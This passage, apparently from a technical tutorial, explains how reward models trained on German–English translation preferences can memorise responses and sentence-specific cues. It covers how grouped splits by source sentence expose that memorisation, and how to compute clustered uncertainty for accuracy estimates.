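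In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained on real data learn simple, widely shared patterns first and fit the exceptions later, which is one reason early stopping can help. This is less reassuring for preference data, because a simple, widely shared pattern may be a general shortcut that the model learns before training is stopped.

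A developer could run the same test on a reward model. If each sentence has four translations, however, labelling the six comparisons by coin toss would often produce a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. A model that memorised as much as possible would get at most one label wrong per sentence, but would still average only about 90% on its training pairs. Shuffling the ranking of the translations within each sentence avoids cycles, so a model can reach 100%.

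The offset cancels in this test too, and a general shortcut can match random rankings only slightly better than chance. High training accuracy on shuffled rankings would therefore have to come mostly from recalling individual responses and using sentence-specific cues. But the test measures how much a model can memorise, and the same model may memorise much less when the real labels contain a pattern that is easier to learn than the individual rankings.

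### Cases that strain the definitions

Near-identical source sentences make it unclear what counts as a group. For example, the training data might contain "Der Zug fällt heute aus" ("The train is cancelled today") and the test data "Der Zug fällt morgen aus" ("The train is cancelled tomorrow"). Their translations differ only in that one word, and annotators rank them in the same order. A model that has memorised the scores of the training responses will probably do well on the test sentence, and this will look like generalisation because the exact source sentence is new. The two sentences should count as one source group because the model's success on one depends on having trained on the other.

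For the purpose of defining memorisation, two sentences belong to one group if the ranking for one reveals the ranking for the other. Similar wording is not a sufficient test. "Der Zug fällt heute nicht aus" also differs by just one word, but it means that the train will run today, so "The train is cancelled today" is a serious mistranslation. A model that relies on response recall would still give that translation a high score, while a model that compares it with the source would not.

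A cue can also be a true rule of translation. "Ausfallen" means "to be cancelled" when the subject is a train, a flight or a school lesson, but "Ihm fallen die Haare aus" means that his hair is falling out. A model trained on the train sentence might learn the rule for scheduled events, or only that "cancelled" wins for that sentence. Both fit the training pairs equally well, and more translations of the train sentence are unlikely to tell them apart. Testing the model on a sentence about a flight would show whether it applies the cue beyond the train sentence, and testing it on the hair sentence would show whether it applies the cue even where the literal translation is right.

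"Sentence-specific" therefore describes how widely the model applies a cue, whether or not the cue is correct. If a model learned the true rule from the train sentence alone, its correct answers on that sentence would still count as memorisation, because they would depend on that sentence being in the training data. The same rule would also help it with sentences about flights, so a model can memorise and generalise from the same example.

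### When memorisation helps

Vitaly Feldman (2020) turned this observation into a general argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* He assumes that data come from many small subpopulations, such as sentences with a particular rare verb, and that many of these appear only once in the training data. He also assumes that the right answer for one subpopulation can't be inferred from the others, and that the training and test data come from the same distribution.

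A subpopulation that appears once in n training examples will then make up very roughly 1/n of the test data. The learner can't distinguish a lone example that is typical of a rare subpopulation from one that is mislabelled. If it ignores all such examples, it will do badly on every rare subpopulation that reappears. Each adds only a little error, but the total can be large, so a learner has to fit the lone examples to get close to the best possible accuracy.

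The benefit depends on how long the tail of rare constructions is. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard formula for the frequency of rare events, gives a rough figure. Suppose each of the 200 sentences has one characteristic construction, and 15 constructions appear exactly twice. Then an estimated 2 × 15/200, or 15%, of new sentences will have a construction that appeared exactly once in training. Memorising the right rule for each of those constructions could help with these new sentences.

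The argument supports learning cues that are true rules for rare constructions. It doesn't support learning sentence offsets, which don't affect comparisons between responses to the same source sentence. It supports recalling responses only where the same texts recur, as they might in a railway's announcements. It also doesn't imply that reward models memorise the right examples. Verhoeven and colleagues found that memorisation was concentrated on pairs with a clear winner, where it should be least necessary.

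The assumption that rare cases can't be inferred from others is also weaker for a pretrained reward model, which may already have learned the meaning of "ausfallen" in pretraining. Suppose the model initially orders 90% of pairs with rare constructions correctly, and 84% of the labels are right, the figure implied by the agreement between InstructGPT's labellers. If the errors are independent, the model and the label disagree on about 23% of pairs, and the label is right in only 37% of those cases, so fitting every label would do more harm than good. If the model's initial ordering were right for only 70% of pairs, the label would be right in 69% of the disagreements, and memorising it would usually help.

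## Splitting by source sentence and what the gap shows

Response recall and sentence-specific cues mostly raise a reward model's accuracy on sentences it has trained on, so a developer can look for both by comparing that accuracy with its accuracy on new sentences. How the developer splits the data determines whether a test measures accuracy on trained sentences or new ones.

A *random pair split* assigns each preference pair to training or test independently, regardless of its source sentence. Shuffling the file of comparisons and using the last fifth for testing has almost the same effect.

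A *response-level split* assigns individual responses to the training or test part instead. The developer trains on pairs whose responses are both in the training part and tests on pairs whose responses are both in the test part. If each response has a 20% chance of going to the test part, 64% of pairs are used for training, 4% are used for testing, and the other 32% are discarded. No test response appears in training, so the reward model can't benefit from memorizing exact responses. But the training data often includes other translations of the same German sentence, so the model can still benefit from learning cues specific to that sentence.

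A *grouped split* assigns whole source groups, so that no source sentence is on both sides. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of how to identify the authors of Romanian texts, states the rule formally. If G_train, G_val and G_test are the sets of groups used for training, validation and testing, then

G_train ∩ G_val = ∅, G_train ∩ G_test = ∅, G_val ∩ G_test = ∅

and every fragment of a text goes wherever the text goes. In preference data, every response and every pair goes wherever its source sentence goes.

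### Grouped cross-validation step by step

A single grouped split with a 20% test share would test the translation project's reward model on only 40 sentences. Grouped k-fold cross-validation repeats the split k times so that each sentence is in the test data once. With k = 5, the steps are:

1. Label every preference pair with an identifier for its source sentence, and give near-identical sentences the same identifier.
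2. Shuffle the identifiers and divide them into five folds of 40 sentences, or 240 pairs.
3. Set one fold aside for testing. From the other 160 sentences, set aside another 20 as validation data.
4. Train a reward model on the remaining 140 sentences (840 pairs), using the validation data to decide when to stop. Then measure its accuracy on the test fold.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other folds, starting from the same pretrained model each time.
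6. Average the five accuracies.

The validation data in step 3 must also consist of whole groups. If the developer instead took random pairs from the training sentences, validation accuracy could keep rising as the model memorised those sentences, and training would stop too late. *CHiPS* follows the same principle for every setting it tunes, and uses the final test set only once.

When groups differ in size, an average over pairs gives larger groups more weight, as it does in the training loss. Averaging within each group first gives every source sentence equal weight.

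Splitting by source sentence depends on correct identifiers. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features* used a dataset in which the same participant numbers appeared in different diagnostic folders, so it had to identify each person by both folder and number. A translation project that merges files from several years can have the opposite problem, with one German sentence listed under two numbers. A grouped split could then put one copy on each side.

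### How much a random pair split leaks

Suppose the developer uses a random pair split and gives each pair a 20% chance of going to the test data. A test pair has five siblings, the other pairs from its source sentence. All five join it in the test data with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. The probability that at least one sibling is in the training data is therefore

1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97%

Of about 240 test pairs, the expected number without a sibling in training is less than 0.1. Even if the developer used half the data for testing, 97% of test pairs would still have a sibling in training.

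The model has usually trained on both translations in a test pair too. Each translation appears in two other pairs, and the probability that at least one of those is in the training data is 1 − 0.2², or 0.96. The probability that this is true of both translations is 0.96², or about 0.92. A sentence is new to the model only if all six of its pairs go to the test data, which has a probability of 0.000064. The developer would need about 78 random splits, on average, to get one new sentence.

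The problem comes from having several pairs per source sentence. If each sentence has only one pair, splitting by sentence is the same as splitting by pair.

### A lookup table that passes the test

A lookup table can do well on a random pair split without modeling language at all. It scores each translation in the training data by its share of wins there and gives any other translation a neutral score of one half.

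Suppose each sentence has K responses with a consistent ranking, and the developer holds out one random pair per sentence. Let i and j be the ranks of the better and worse responses in that pair. Response i beats the K − i responses ranked below it, but its win over response j is held out, so the table records K − i − 1 wins in K − 2 comparisons. Response j beats K − j responses, and its held-out comparison is a loss, so the table records all K − j wins, also in K − 2 comparisons.

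The table orders the pair correctly when K − i − 1 is greater than K − j, which means that j − i is greater than 1. If the two responses are neighbours in the ranking, j − i = 1 and their scores are equal. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a correct answer, as random guessing would earn. There are K − 1 neighbouring pairs among K(K − 1)/2, a share of 2/K. The expected accuracy is therefore

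1 − ½ · (2/K) = 1 − 1/K

For the four translations of the train sentence, the table's accuracy is 75%. If the held-out pair is "cancelled today" against "late today", the first has won both its other comparisons and the second has won one of two, so the table gets the pair right. If the pair is "cancelled today" against "has been cancelled for today", both have won all their other comparisons, so the table is right only by chance. Its accuracy is 90% with 10 responses per sentence and 94% with 18, as in the WMT 2025 evaluation.

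Under a grouped split, the table has no entry for any test translation, so every score is one half. Every pair is therefore a tie, and accuracy is 50%.

Without some knowledge of language, no method could use the same labels to beat 1 − 1/K, because when the held-out pair are neighbours in the ranking, all the other labels are the same whichever of the two is better. A random pair split with a 20% test share removes more of the useful labels, and the table's accuracy for K = 4 falls to about 72%.

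The derivation does not depend on translation quality, so the table would also reach 75% if someone shuffled each sentence's ranking before deriving the pairs. It would fall to 50% if every label were a separate coin toss, because the training labels would then carry no information about the held-out label. Pairs from one ranking or one set of ratings are therefore the most exposed to this kind of leak.

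Leakage can also push accuracy below chance. Suppose the project keeps only the three pairs between neighbours in each ranking, as Bao and colleagues did to counter repetition, and holds one of them out. If it holds out the pair in second and third place, the table's training data still shows the second translation losing to the first and the third beating the fourth, so the table wrongly scores the third above the second. It also gets each of the other two pairs wrong when that pair is held out, so its accuracy is 0%.

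### Reading the split gap

The split gap is accuracy under a random pair split minus accuracy under a grouped split, for the same training recipe. For the lookup table with K = 4 and one held-out pair per sentence, the gap is 25 percentage points.

The gap reflects response recall and sentence-specific cues, because both help far more on sentences seen in training than on new ones. It doesn't reveal shortcuts that work equally well on both. If the shorter translation wins 65% of the project's comparisons, a model that always prefers the shorter one scores about 65% under either split, so its gap is about zero even though it has learned nothing about German. Sentence offsets don't affect the gap either, since they cancel in every comparison. A small gap therefore means only that the model's accuracy doesn't depend much on the particular sentences it trained on.

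A good model can also memorise a lot and still show a modest gap. Suppose a reward model correctly orders 70% of pairs from new source sentences and has memorised everything in the lookup table. With K = 4, the memorised scores correctly order half the held-out pairs in a random pair split. If the model gets 70% of the other half right, its accuracy under that split is 85%. The gap is 15 points, compared with 25 for the table, although both have memorised the same scores.

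Under a random pair split, a model may even score higher by repeating annotators' mistakes. An annotator who misranks one translation can make several labels wrong. If one of those labels is in the training set and another is in the test set, a model that has learned the first is more likely to reproduce the second, which the test counts as correct.

The gap has another cause besides memorisation. With a 20% test share, the random pair split trains on nearly all 200 sentences and the grouped split on only 160, so the grouped model has seen less variety. A developer can remove this difference by using one model for both measurements. They set aside 40 whole sentences and one pair from each of the other 160, then train on the remaining 800 pairs. They can then compare accuracy on the 160 pairs from familiar sentences with accuracy on the 240 pairs from new ones. Rotating which 40 sentences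 are held out, as in cross-validation, evens out differences in difficulty, but the estimate will still be uncertain with so few test sentences.

### Evidence that the split matters

No published study seems to compare a random pair split with a grouped split for a single full reward model trained on several responses per source sentence. The closest comparison is a correction in Kirin's *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026). Kirin trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal states without changing the model, to identify the preferred reply in pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of chat comparisons.

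An earlier version of the paper reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe. Its data contained each pair twice, once as the difference between the two replies' internal states and once as that difference with the sign reversed. The split treated these rows as separate examples, so the test set contained sign-reversed copies of training examples, and a probe that gets one row right always gets the other right too. When Kirin kept both rows on the same side of the split, accuracy was 61.5%. The 23-point drop does not isolate the effect of the leak, because the earlier figure came from 1,000 examples and the later one from 8,000 held-out pairs.

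Another probe judged one reply at a time, and the earlier version had split its data by reply. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training data, with the same conversation and the opposite label. The probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label, and its accuracy was 21.75%, compared with 54.9% when the data was split by pair. The earlier version had treated the low figure as a finding about how the model represents preferences, so a leak can mislead even when it lowers accuracy. Kirin recommends counting the pairs that appear on both sides of a split, which should be zero. For a reward model, the developer should instead count the source sentences that appear on both sides.

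Medical researchers have compared the two kinds of split more directly, using data in which each group is one person's repeated measurements. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, used 10,299 records from phone sensors carried by 30 people to classify six activities, such as walking and lying down. Splitting the records at random gave an error rate of about 2%, even with data from only two people. When they held out whole people, the error rate was 27% with two people and about 7% with all 30.

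Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients, which let them measure the true error on new ones. Holding out all of a patient's data gave an estimate close to the true error, while random splits greatly underestimated it. The difference shrank as the number of patients grew, because each patient became harder to recognise. This suggests that the split gap should also be largest for projects with few source sentences.

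The comparison with translation has limits. In a diagnosis task, all of a person's records have the same label, so recognising the person is enough to give the answer. To order two translations of a German sentence from memory, the model must also have memorised something about the translations. But the source sentence is easy to identify because it is part of the reward model's input.

The mistake is still widespread in medicine. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 63 papers that used neural networks to detect disorders from brain recordings. Most had split the recordings into short segments without keeping each person's segments together. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a review of diagnostic systems, found that studies that cut brain scans into slices rarely reported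 whether they had kept each patient's slices together.

### Is a grouped split too pessimistic?

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) sets out a disagreement between Saeb and colleagues and Max Little, who reviewed their paper. Little argued that holding out whole people can make the estimate too low. If each person's measurements form their own cluster, removing a person removes part of the pattern the model needs to learn. The training and test data then have different distributions, and the model underfits. He also pointed out that the estimates vary a lot when there are few people.

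Removing a German sentence can likewise remove the project's only example of the verb "ausfallen". But if the reward model will score new sentences, those sentences will contain verbs that were absent from its training data, so the lower accuracy is a fair forecast. The estimate is still slightly pessimistic because cross-validation trains on fewer sentences than the final model will. Using more folds reduces this effect.

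The objection is stronger when the reward model will score new responses to sentences it was trained on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during RLHF, a reward model scores only the policy's own outputs for the prompts in the policy's training set. The paper therefore measures accuracy on those prompts. If the translation project trains a policy on the same 200 German sentences, a cue such as "cancelled wins for the train sentence" will often be useful, but it won't raise the accuracy measured with a grouped split.

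A random pair split doesn't match this use either, because it tests the model on old translations, while the policy will write new ones. The developer should hold out responses instead, preferably all the translations from one system. Saeb and his co-authors similarly argue in their reply to Little that a model that predicts how a known patient will fare should be trained on that patient's past and tested on the future, while a random split mixes the two.

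Varoquaux, the other reviewer, concluded that the intended use should dictate the split. For translation, this gives:

| What the reward model will score | Matching test data |
|---|---|
| Missing comparisons between translations already in the data | Random pairs |
| New translations of the same sentences | Held-out responses, or all translations by a held-out system |
| New sentences | Held-out source groups |
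| Sentences from new documents | Held-out documents |
| New sentences translated by a new system | Held-out sentences and a held-out system together |

Some developers deliberately use the reward model on inputs it wasn't trained on. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, and used separate sets of questions for training the reward model and for reinforcement learning. Because the reward model had seen none of the reinforcement learning questions, only a test on new questions could show how well it would do on them.

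Some experimental evidence supports matching the test prompts to the intended use. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and optimised a policy against each one. They treated each reward model as the true standard and checked how well the others' accuracy predicted the quality of the resulting policies. On identical prompts, the rank correlation was about 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. As they paraphrased more of the test prompts, the correlation for reinforcement learning steadily weakened, while the correlation for best-of-n was less affected.

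Little suggested running both kinds of split and treating an unexpected discrepancy as a sign that the model is relying on identity. This discrepancy is the split gap, and it is useful even to a developer who rejects the grouped figure as a forecast. Little also warned that a grouped split can give false confidence. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can diagnose by age, and holding out whole people won't reveal it.

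### What a grouped split still lets through

Near-identical sentences are the simplest leak to fix. *Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (2026) includes a scale for grading how far a translation test item has leaked into other material:

| Grade | What the material contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | The source sentence or the reference translation, word for word |
| 4 | A rewording with the same meaning, or another good translation of the same source |
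| 3 | A long shared phrase, such as more than half the sentence, or a rare term central to the translation |
| 2 | The same template with different content words |
| 1 | A few common words |
| 0 | Nothing related |

"Der Zug fällt morgen aus" shares three consecutive words out of five with the sentence about today's train, so it would probably get a 3. So would "Der Zug fällt heute nicht aus", although its translations have a different ranking. When splitting the data, it makes sense to merge everything graded 3 or above, because separating two related sentences can cause leakage between the splits, while merging two unrelated ones only makes the groups slightly larger. If sentence A resembles B and B resembles C, the developer has to put all three in one group.

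Ouyang and colleagues used a rougher filter for InstructGPT, removing prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. They also limited each user to 200 prompts and split the data by user. A user's prompts probably resemble each other in topic and wording, much as sentences from one document share names and terminology. If the translation project's 200 sentences come from 20 documents, it is safer to hold out whole documents than individual sentences.

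The pretrained model behind a reward model may have read the test sentences, or published translations of them, before the developer collected any preferences. No split of the preference data can undo that, so the only protection is to test on new text. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test for chat reward models, from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. They also checked the prompts for overlap with 20 widely used evaluations. Models that led the older RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on the new test.

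The new prompts don't account for all of that drop, because the format is also harder. On RewardBench, a model chooses between two responses, while on RewardBench 2 it must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing gives 25%. A model that scores the correct response above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, would pick the correct one in only 0.9³, or 73%, of cases, a drop of 17 points from the format alone. More direct evidence of leakage is that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the ones Malik and colleagues trained, which they read as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the older test.

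If the same people label the training and test data, a reward model can learn their personal tastes. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by dividing their labellers into five groups and holding out each group in turn while training on the other four, with three random seeds. The reward models predicted the held-out labellers' preferences with 69.6% accuracy (± 0.9), compared with 72.4% (± 0.4) for the labellers they were trained on. The 2.8-point gap is small, and the higher figure is close to the 72.6% rate at which the labellers agreed with each other. But these labellers had passed the same screening test and worked from shared instructions, so annotators hired by a different client might differ more.

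A preference for one translation system's style doesn't depend on the source sentence, so a reward model that learns it can still use it on the held-out sentences in a grouped split. The same is true of a language model's biases if it supplies the labels. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines one such bias, in which a judge model favours the outputs of other models trained on text it generated.

A change in the responses may do more harm than a change in the source sentences. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took English posts and summaries and used machine translation to put the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They then tested a reward model that had trained on the English data:

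| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Translating the posts lowered performance by 2 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by more than 6. The experiment used one small reward model, and machine translation may have changed which summary was better. Translating the text is also a much larger change than replacing one translation system with another. Still, the result suggests that testing only on new source sentences can miss the larger risk, which comes from changes in the responses being scored. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that implicit reward models lose up to 7% in accuracy when they score responses from a different policy.

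Even a careful split of existing data can underestimate the error on the next batch. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) trained a model to predict the quality of translations between German and English. The typical error was 0.630 on the standard test split and 0.813 on a newly drawn sample, almost 30% higher. Two splits designed to be more demanding gave errors of 0.652 and 0.626, so developers could not have foreseen the increase from either one.

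### Why crossed groups force a choice

Sentences are nested in documents, so holding out a document also holds out its sentences. Systems and annotators, however, are crossed with sentences. In the translation project, each of the four systems translated all 200 sentences. If the developer put any two pairs that share a sentence or a system in the same group, all 1,200 pairs would end up in one group, leaving none to test on.

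The developer can separate both sentences and systems only by discarding data. If they hold out 40 sentences and one system, they can train on the three pairs from each of the other 160 sentences that don't involve the held-out system, which gives 480 pairs. They can test on the three pairs from each held-out sentence that do involve that system, which gives 120. The other 600 pairs involve either a held-out sentence or the held-out system, but not both, so the developer has to leave them out. If five annotators each labelled a random fifth of the pairs and the developer also held out one annotator, about 384 pairs would remain for training and 24 for testing.

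Separate splits by sentence, system and annotator can each use all 1,200 pairs. But a split by system alone puts the same sentences in both training and test. The test pairs then compare a new translation with an old one, so a model that had only memorised the three old scores would get about 67% of them right, by the same reasoning as for the fifth translation of the train sentence. To rule that out, the developer has to hold out sentences as well and lose the 600 pairs.

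## How certain an accuracy is when test sentences are few

Holding out 40 of the project's 200 German sentences leaves 240 preference pairs for testing. Suppose the reward model orders 168 of them correctly, an accuracy of 70%. If the 240 results were independent, the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true accuracy on new sentences, would be

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 240) ≈ 0.030

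or 3.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the developer would report 70% ± 5.8.

That interval is too narrow, because the model tends to get pairs from the same sentence right or wrong together. An unfamiliar idiom can mislead it on several pairs at once, and if it scores one translation far too high, it misranks that translation against every better one it is paired with.

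### The design effect

The intra-group correlation, ρ, measures how similar results are within a source group. It is the share of the variance in results that lies between sentences:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between sentences and σ_w² is the variance within them. If ρ is 0, knowing that the model got one pair right doesn't help predict whether it got the other pairs from that sentence right. If ρ is 1, the model gets all six of a sentence's pairs right or all six wrong.

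The design effect is the factor by which this correlation multiplies the variance of an average. For groups of m pairs it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 6 and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.5. The 240 pairs then carry as much information as 240/2.5 = 96 independent pairs, so the standard error is 4.7 points and the interval widens to 70% ± 9.2 points.

Real values of ρ vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it for two tests of language models. It was 0.74 for maths problems made from the same template, and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same code repository. Neither test consists of preference pairs, but the two values give an idea of the possible range:

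| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of pairs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 240 | 3.0 points | ± 5.8 |
| 0.037 | 1.2 | 203 | 3.2 points | ± 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 96 | 4.7 points | ± 9.2 |
| 0.74 | 4.7 | 51 | 6.4 points | ± 12.6 |

Adding pairs from the same sentences soon stops helping. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that a group of correlated observations, however large, is never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, the limit is equivalent to 3.3 independent pairs per sentence, and six pairs already provide the equivalent of 2.4. If 18 systems translated each of the 40 test sentences, the developer would have 6,120 pairs, but the standard error would fall only from 4.7 to 4.0 points. Testing on 80 sentences with four translations each would lower it to 3.3 points.

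Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed annotation budget, testing with more responses per prompt made accuracy a better predictor of how good the optimised policy would be. This seems to be the opposite advice, but they were trying to predict policy quality rather than estimate average accuracy precisely. With 2,733 distinct prompts, they also had no shortage of prompts.

The design effect applies to an average over test pairs. It doesn't measure how much a model learns from training pairs, so it doesn't imply that a model learns the same amount from 1,200 training pairs as from 480 independent ones. If two test pairs always give the same result, the second adds nothing to the accuracy estimate, but if the same pairs were used for training, the model might learn about a verb from one and punctuation from the other.

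### Estimating ρ from test results

The developer can estimate ρ by counting the correct pairs for each sentence. Suppose the 168 correct pairs are distributed like this:

| Correct pairs out of six | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sentences | 13 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

*Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF*, a comparison of methods for medical trials, gives the usual estimates of the two variances:

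σ_b² = (MSB − MSW)/m and σ_w² = MSW

MSB, the between-group mean square, is m times the variance of the sentences' accuracies. MSW, the within-group mean square, is the average variance of the results within a sentence. For these counts, MSB is 0.523 and MSW is 0.150, so σ_b² is 0.062 and ρ is about 0.29.

Some correlation arises because pairs share translations. If a reward model gives the four translations random scores and the labels follow a consistent ranking, the number of correct pairs has a variance of 13/6. Independent pairs would have a variance of 6/4, so the design effect is 1.44. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* recovers ρ from a design effect by subtracting 1 and dividing by m − 1, which here gives 0.09. A larger value suggests that sentences also differ in difficulty or in how reliable their labels are.

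*How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* warns that the estimate is often very imprecise when there are few groups. Qiu recommends at least 15 groups. With six, predictions of how much the standard deviation would grow were off by −38% to +20%. Cross-validation helps because it provides results for all 200 sentences. The value also depends on the model, so a developer should estimate it again after changing the training recipe.

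### Clustered standard errors and the sentence-level bootstrap

A clustered standard error accounts for the correlation directly, with no need to estimate ρ first. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it whenever test questions come in related groups. It can be written as

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

where n is the number of pairs, s_ic is 1 if the model orders pair i of sentence c correctly and 0 if it does not, and s̄ is the overall accuracy. At 70% accuracy, a sentence has 4.2 correct pairs on average. The developer subtracts 4.2 from each sentence's count, squares the result and adds up the squares, which gives 122.4 for the counts above. The square root is 11.1, and dividing by 240 gives a standard error of 4.6 points.

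The correction can be large. Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for three language-model tests. The clustered error was 1.1 times the ordinary one on RACE-H and 3.05 times on DROP, both of which ask several questions about each passage. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in several languages. Miller advises reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions, so the project would report "240 pairs from 40 sentences". *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes clustered standard errors.

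A bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling the test data. To respect the groups, it has to resample whole sentences:

1. Score every test translation once and record whether the model orders each pair correctly.
2. Draw 40 sentences at random from the 40 test sentences, with replacement. If a sentence comes up twice, include all six of its pairs twice.
3. Calculate the accuracy over the resulting 240 pairs.
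4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these accuracies as the 95% interval.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple accuracy, and here it gives the same standard error as the formula, 4.6 points. It is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula. Neither method accounts for the variation from retraining the model on different sentences.

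The split gap is uncertain too. In the earlier example, a model scored 85% on 160 pairs from familiar sentences, one pair per sentence, and 70% on 240 pairs from 40 new sentences. If ρ is 0.3, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 4 to 26 points. This is enough to show that a gap exists, but not to estimate its size precisely.

### Comparing two reward models

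When two reward models are tested on the same sentences, some of the luck in the choice of sentences affects both and cancels in the difference. A paired comparison takes advantage of this:

1. Test both models on the same 40 sentences.
2. For each pair, record +1 if only model A is right, −1 if only model B is right, and 0 otherwise.
3. Average these values to get the difference in accuracy.
4. Resample whole sentences as before, keeping both models' results together, and recalculate the difference each time.
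5. Check whether the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

Miller's clustered formula also works here, with the values from step 2 in place of s_ic. If each model has a standard error of 4.7 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also 4.7. Treating the two results as unrelated would give 6.6.

Even so, 40 sentences can distinguish only models whose accuracies differ widely. A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 13 points. Detecting a 3-point improvement would take about 760 test sentences, nearly four times as many as the whole project has.

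The relevant ρ is now the one for the differences, which may be much smaller than the ρ for either model's results. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated the ρ of the differences for closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, using the test's 14 subjects as groups. The median was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, that gives a design effect of 1.9.

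A developer who compares many reward models will find some apparent improvements by chance. *evalci* can adjust for this across all the comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead fits one statistical model to all the results, with a separate difficulty term for each group. That model assumes that questions are equally correlated in every group, while Miller's formula does not.

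### When the intervals fail

Clustered standard errors and the sentence-level bootstrap both use the test sentences to estimate how much sentences vary. They tend to underestimate this variation when there are few sentences. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb from the econometricians Cameron and Miller that calls for about 50 groups. The project has 40 test sentences, slightly fewer than that.

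Qiu measured how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true score on the maths test. Each sample had 100 problems, spread over different numbers of templates:

| Templates | Ordinary interval | Bootstrap over templates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 51% | 85% |

On the programming test, the bootstrap's coverage fell to zero when all the tasks came from one repository, because every resample was then identical. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from separate data and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the maths test, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. The separate data must not share templates with the test. Similarly, a translation project would have to estimate ρ from sentences that are not in its test set.

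*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a Bayesian method for small tests. The method assumes that each group's accuracy varies around an overall accuracy, and it infers which overall values are plausible. In the paper's simulations with grouped questions, only this method had the right coverage at every sample size. But it had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same distributions it assumed. Its default assumptions also put 90% of the prior probability on a within-group correlation ρ above 0.3. With few sentences, a developer should check whether a different prior changes the interval.

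Unequal groups cause a separate problem. If 39 test sentences have six pairs each and one has 153, that one sentence supplies 40% of the pairs, so the result depends heavily on how often the bootstrap draws that sentence. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) found that methods based on the jackknife, which recalculates the result with one group left out at a time, coped well with very uneven groups. Averaging within each sentence first removes the excess weight, but it then measures accuracy on a typical sentence rather than a typical pair.

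### Choosing settings without favouring memorisation

When a developer chooses settings, validation pairs from training sentences favour models that memorise, and the effect can be large.

Suppose one model stops training early, memorises nothing, and orders 70% of pairs correctly on any sentence. Another trains for longer and memorises the scores of its training translations, but orders 66% of pairs correctly on new sentences. With four translations per sentence and one held-out pair from each, the memorised scores are enough to order half the validation pairs correctly, as with the lookup table. If the second model gets 66% of the rest right, its validation accuracy is 83%. The developer would choose it because its validation accuracy is 13 points higher, although it is 4 points worse on new sentences.

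Grouped validation data remove this bias, but the winning setting's score is still too high because luck helped it win. With 20 validation sentences and ρ = 0.3, the standard error is 6.6 points. If ten settings all have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the highest score will be about 77% on average.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed on artificial data that the best cross-validation score found during tuning can make a classifier look better than it is. Each dataset had 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random features, so there was nothing to learn. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and recorded the lowest error estimate for each. That estimate was below 30% on 18.5% of datasets for one classifier and on 38% for the other, although both did no better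 than chance on new data. Nested cross-validation brought the estimates close to the true error.

Nested grouped cross-validation repeats the choice of settings inside each training set:

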